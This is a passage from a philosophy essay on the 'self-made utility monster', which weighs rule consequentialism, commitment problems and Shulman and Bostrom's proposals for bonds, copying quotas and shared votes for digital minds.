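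The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on people's behaviour, multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on the total. It is negative in Cleo's case because a more generous policy encourages her to train, and her training lowers the total. The best plan is therefore less generous than the policy that looks best after she has trained.

Even an uncertain refusal can deter her. If she trains and the distributor refuses her, she ends up with −2 points. If the distributor gives in, she has 3.66, and if she never trains, she has 1. If she maximises expected welfare, she will train only when the chance of the distributor giving in is above 53 per cent. Training that uses up less of her welfare is harder to deter. If it uses up 3.92 points, the level above which training lowers the total, she will train for a 34 per cent chance of success. A distributor who held firm two times in three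 would therefore deter any one person from wasteful training of this kind.

Even that may be too much to expect of a kind distributor. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described the Samaritan's dilemma. In ProMarket's account, a Samaritan gives money to a man who takes it and doesn't work. If she stopped, he would start working, and she could then help him on better terms. But until then she would have to watch him go hungry, and Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to bear that. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds that altruism alone does not create the dilemma, because the Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who does nothing in return. A total utilitarian does not have that dislike and regrets only the welfare that Cleo used up in training.

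The distributor also gains less from refusing Cleo than the Samaritan gains from refusing the idle man, because the idle man can find work next week and Cleo can never recover her 5 points. Refusing her does good only if other people hear about it and decide not to train. If she is the last person who could ever enlarge themselves, refusing her does no good, and a distributor who cares only about effects should give her the units.

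Buchanan looked partly to constitutional rules that everyone would adopt. Such rules can be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule that there will never be flood relief with rules that set out in advance how to respond to different circumstances. Likewise, a distributor could promise everyone one unit forever or publish a list of charges for different enlargements.

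A government's temptation to break its promises can also work against the person who enlarges herself. Kydland and Prescott note that once a product has been invented, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it. But always doing so would discourage inventors, so governments grant patents and honour those patents. If enlargement made Cleo much more productive, a government might similarly have to promise her some of the proceeds and then keep that promise instead of sharing them all out.

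### Keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good

Suppose the community has adopted the rule, Cleo has enlarged anyway, and giving her more would now raise the total. Rule consequentialists think that giving her more may still be wrong, because they judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule Consequentialism*). In the best-known version, Brad Hooker's, the right code is the one that would have the best expected effects on welfare, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it (Woollard 2022, *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*).

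Hooker says "overwhelming majority" rather than "everyone" so that the code has to deal with people who reject it. If everyone accepted the rule about shares, nobody would enlarge themselves to get more, and the code would not need to cover people who did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a figure of about 90 per cent, which leaves enough dissenters that the code needs rules for treating them, including self-made monsters that already exist.

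Whether the best code would include the rule about shares is an empirical question. "One share each" would be easy for everyone to learn, but it would discourage worthwhile enlargements as well as ruinous ones, and nobody knows how common either kind would be.

Critics object that rule consequentialism collapses into judging each act separately, because we can always improve a rule by adding an exception for cases where breaking it does more good. For the rule about shares, the natural exception would exempt people who have already enlarged, who are the only people the rule restricts. Rule consequentialists can reply that a known exception changes people's behaviour. This one would give everyone a reason to enlarge, so a code with it would have worse effects than a code without it.

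In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep a moral rule when we know that breaking it would prevent misery. He regards moral rules as rules of thumb and compares them to a nautical almanac that is right 99 per cent of the time. Sailors who are too busy for long calculations do well to trust it, but a navigator who has done the calculations and is sure of them would be foolish to follow the almanac instead.

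Smart applies this to a secret promise. A friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, but a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart thinks he ought to give it to the hospital, because nobody else knows of the promise and so breaking it won't weaken anyone's trust in promises. He admits that in practice he would probably keep his word, and that other people would be right to condemn him if they learned he had broken it.

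An agent who agrees with Smart and meets a self-made monster should therefore ask who else might enlarge their own capacity for welfare. The agent should give the monster resources if nobody else can do the same, but it may be right to refuse if thousands of people are waiting to see what happens, because their reactions are among the consequences of refusing.

But this agent may not be able to deter anyone. Suppose ten people could enlarge, one after another, and all of them know how the agent reasons. The tenth will get the larger share, because there is no one left to deter. Refusing the ninth would not change what the tenth expects, so the ninth will get it too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. If everyone knew that the agent would keep the rule regardless, nobody would enlarge for the sake of a larger share. So being a rule-worshipper can have better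 results. Smart could accept this and still say that a rule-worshipper who met a monster would do the wrong thing.

Rule consequentialists have another answer to the charge that they value good consequences but forbid people to bring them about. They can say that their aim is to act in ways they can defend impartially, not to produce the greatest good, and that rules chosen for their effects are the best account of what that involves. This is consistent, but they then need a different argument for their theory. A common one is that it supports moral rules most people already accept, such as those against lying and stealing. That is little help with self-enlargement, about which few people have settled convictions.

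Hooker's code also contains an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so he would not leave a self-made monster in endless agony to protect a rule about shares. People could exploit this by making themselves so needy that refusing them would be a disaster. Woollard argues that what counts as a disaster depends on which rule we would have to break. Preventing one person's year of torture could justify a lie, for example, but might not justify cutting off someone's finger. Woollard also argues that the line need not be precise, and people would find it hard to learn a code that made a massive moral difference between saving *n* people and saving *n* − 1. The vagueness may help deter exploitation, because people who don't know exactly how much suffering would oblige us to help can't inflict just that much on themselves and count on being helped.

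The British philosopher R. M. Hare included both rules and calculation in his account of moral thinking. According to *Richard Hare*, a page on the online utilitarianism textbook's website, he distinguished an intuitive level, which supplies everyday principles such as not stealing, from a critical level. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, explains that, in Hare's view, we should move to the critical level and think like act utilitarians when our everyday rules conflict or none applies.

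When we meet a self-made monster, the rule that we should help whoever would benefit most conflicts with the rule that we should not give in to people who exploit us. We also have no everyday rule for sharing food with a being that enjoys it a million times more than we do. An agent who follows Hare would therefore feed the monster in much the same cases as one who follows Smart. McDonough argues that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed. If so, a rule against rewarding enlargement would give Cleo's neighbours little protection at the intuitive level, because other rules would often conflict with it.

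### Bonds, quotas and shared votes

It is easier to stop people building on a flood plain than to refuse them a dam once they live there. Similarly, charging Cleo before her operation would mean that nobody had to refuse her afterwards. The bonds that Shulman and Bostrom proposed for people who create new minds have the same advantage, as do their proposed permits, which would be issued under a quota.

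A bond ensures that the public never has to choose between supporting a new mind and letting it die. But it favours the rich, who could afford to create far more minds than anyone else. Somebody also has to estimate what the new mind will need, which is difficult if it might live for centuries or enlarge itself.

A quota on copying limits growth far less if new minds get permits of their own. If every mind, including each copy, may make one copy a year, one mind becomes 1,024 in ten years. If only the original may make copies, there will be eleven minds. The second rule protects everyone else, but it denies the copies a freedom that the original has.

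Posting a bond doesn't stop copies from outvoting everyone else, so Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that copies share one vote. If Cleo becomes a hundred people, each gets a hundredth of a vote. This seems fair on the first day, when they would all vote the same way. Twenty years later they may disagree about everything, yet each still has a hundredth of the influence of any neighbour. We could increase a copy's fraction as it came to differ from the others, but then the copies would eventually outvote the neighbours.

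Shulman and Bostrom test such measures by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably limit births, since otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system by having enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. If we would accept such limits for ourselves, similar limits on digital minds may also be acceptable.

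The test is good at exposing rules that single out digital minds merely for being digital, but less good at showing that a rule is fair. The adults who decided how many babies the reactor could make would be protecting their own shares, just as humans would be if they limited digital minds today. A stricter test would be whether someone could accept the rule without knowing whether they would be one of those adults or one of the reactor's children. A bond would probably pass, because it guarantees support for every child. A hundredth of a vote for life would be much harder to justify to someone who might be given it.

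### Equal status and unequal shares

Shulman and Bostrom combine this test with two principles from Bostrom's earlier work with Yudkowsky. Under Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status even if they are made of different materials. Under Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same is true even if they came into existence in different ways.

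The principle about ontogeny seems to conflict with giving Cleo less than a neighbour who was born with *k* = 3. It doesn't strictly apply to her, because she already existed when she enlarged herself. But it would be odd if a later operation could affect a being's status when its origin never could.

A better reply is that people with equal status can be entitled to different things. Imagine two people who are exactly alike, with the same abilities, experiences and moral status, and who remember nothing about last year. Only one of them borrowed £100 that year, so only that person owes it. Similarly, a distributor could give Cleo's pain full weight and still refuse her a larger share because of what she did to get it.

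This reply can't justify every kind of unequal treatment. Some claims, such as the claim not to be tortured, seem to come with status itself. If officials could take away any benefit of equality by citing someone's history, equal status would be worth very little. The borrower's choice to take the loan makes it fair to have her repay it, but not to have her daughter repay it.

The hard case is therefore a successor who did not choose the enlargement. Suppose Cleo raises her *k* to 3, makes a duplicate of herself called Dora, and dies. Dora remembers deciding to enlarge, but on many views of identity she did not exist then, so she did not make that decision. If the rule applies to her, she is worse off because of something another person did. If it doesn't, people can evade it by creating enlarged successors.

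How much Dora can claim depends on what she inherited. If she gets more pleasure from things than others do, then with one unit she is already three times as well off as her neighbours. Her innocence removes one reason for refusing her more, but it isn't a reason to give her more. If she instead inherited a terrible pain that only the resource can relieve, almost every view supports helping her. Cleo is dead and can't be charged, so it would have been better to collect a bond from her before she made the copy.

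Cleo's own enlargement might also produce an innocent successor. Shulman and Bostrom note that radical changes to a human mind risk destroying personal identity. If Cleo doesn't survive such a change, the resulting being never chose it. A small enlargement leaves her clearly responsible but strengthens her claim only a little. One great enough to make her a utility monster may leave nobody to hold responsible, unless it increases her pleasures without changing her memory or character.

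### Minds designed to agree

Another way to keep a rule that reserves a small share for humans would be to create beings who want to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have very good lives, want to protect the human minority, and would design later generations to want the same. They compare this with the common view that we may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

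They worry, however, that it may be wrong to engineer minds to consent. Few people object when parents try to pass on their values through teaching and argument. Many more would object if parents edited a child's genes to make the child respect existing institutions, because this would bypass the child's own mind and will.

Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child's preferences and engineering a digital mind's. Parents can leave the default of human reproduction alone, while programmers may have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered ones, leaving them guilty or frustrated, while a digital mind could perhaps respect humans without inner conflict.

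The first difference shows that programmers have to choose some preferences, but this doesn't justify choosing the ones that suit themselves. Similarly, a judge who has to decide a case still may not decide it for personal gain. The second difference removes one possible harm.

Engineered consent is also poor evidence that an arrangement is fair. If the designers could have made minds that welcomed slavery, we can't infer much about fairness from the fact that these minds welcome a modest reserve for humans. Their agreement still matters, because they will be happier under rules they like and less likely to overturn them. To judge whether the rules are fair, we would have to ask whether minds that nobody had designed to accept them could reasonably do so.

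### Beings who had no say

People who defend the rule as an agreement have to say who agreed to it. Some philosophers appeal to a hypothetical agreement among people who don't know who they will be. If those people want the highest expected welfare, they will choose whichever policy gives the highest average. They will let Cleo have more if she can enlarge herself without using up resources, but they will fix the shares if everyone would otherwise join a ruinous race to enlarge. This agreement therefore gives the same answer as choosing the policy with the best effects.

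Other philosophers imagine a negotiation among people who know all the relevant facts but have no bargaining advantage. In that negotiation, Cleo's neighbours would oppose any policy that left them with fewer resources, unless she compensated them. It is still unclear how to represent beings who don't exist yet, especially because a rule that limits copying affects which of them will exist.

Most people live under laws made before they were born. They usually have less reason to complain about a law that also protects them and that they can change. A rule against rewarding enlargement may meet neither condition. It mainly protects people who have not enlarged themselves, and those people may want to keep it in force even if a future majority opposes it.

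If the rule is a policy that people adopted for its effects, it should lose its authority when those effects end. Hooker's formula raises this problem because its comparison of codes leaves out generations that come after any development that makes demanding codes much easier to learn. Beings who could redesign their own minds would probably belong to those generations. They would then need a different code, or have to live by one that people chose without considering how easily such beings could learn a better one.

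Mulgan's *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity* explains the features of rule consequentialism as departures from an act consequentialist ideal, each made because humans are finite and fallible. If so, wiser beings would need our rules less. But a being can have a huge capacity for pleasure without being any wiser, and wisdom would not remove the commitment problem, since Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to policymakers who know exactly what their actions will do. Perfectly informed beings could still predict that the distributor would give in, and enlarge themselves for that reason.

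If our ancestors, none of whom could read, had ruled that people who learned to read must never get a larger share of paper, we would not feel bound by the rule. But if some of those ancestors were still alive and relied on the rule for their food, we would have a strong reason to keep feeding them. Similarly, people now can ask for a guarantee that they won't lose what they need to live well, but they have a much weaker claim to decide how enlarged beings should divide everything else among themselves.

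Later beings could get a say in the guarantee through a regular vote on whether to keep it, but whoever decided how to count copies would largely decide the result. If every copy had a full vote, a mind that could copy itself quickly might abolish the guarantee at the first vote. If a hundred copies shared one vote, they might be unable to change the guarantee even when almost everyone alive wanted to.
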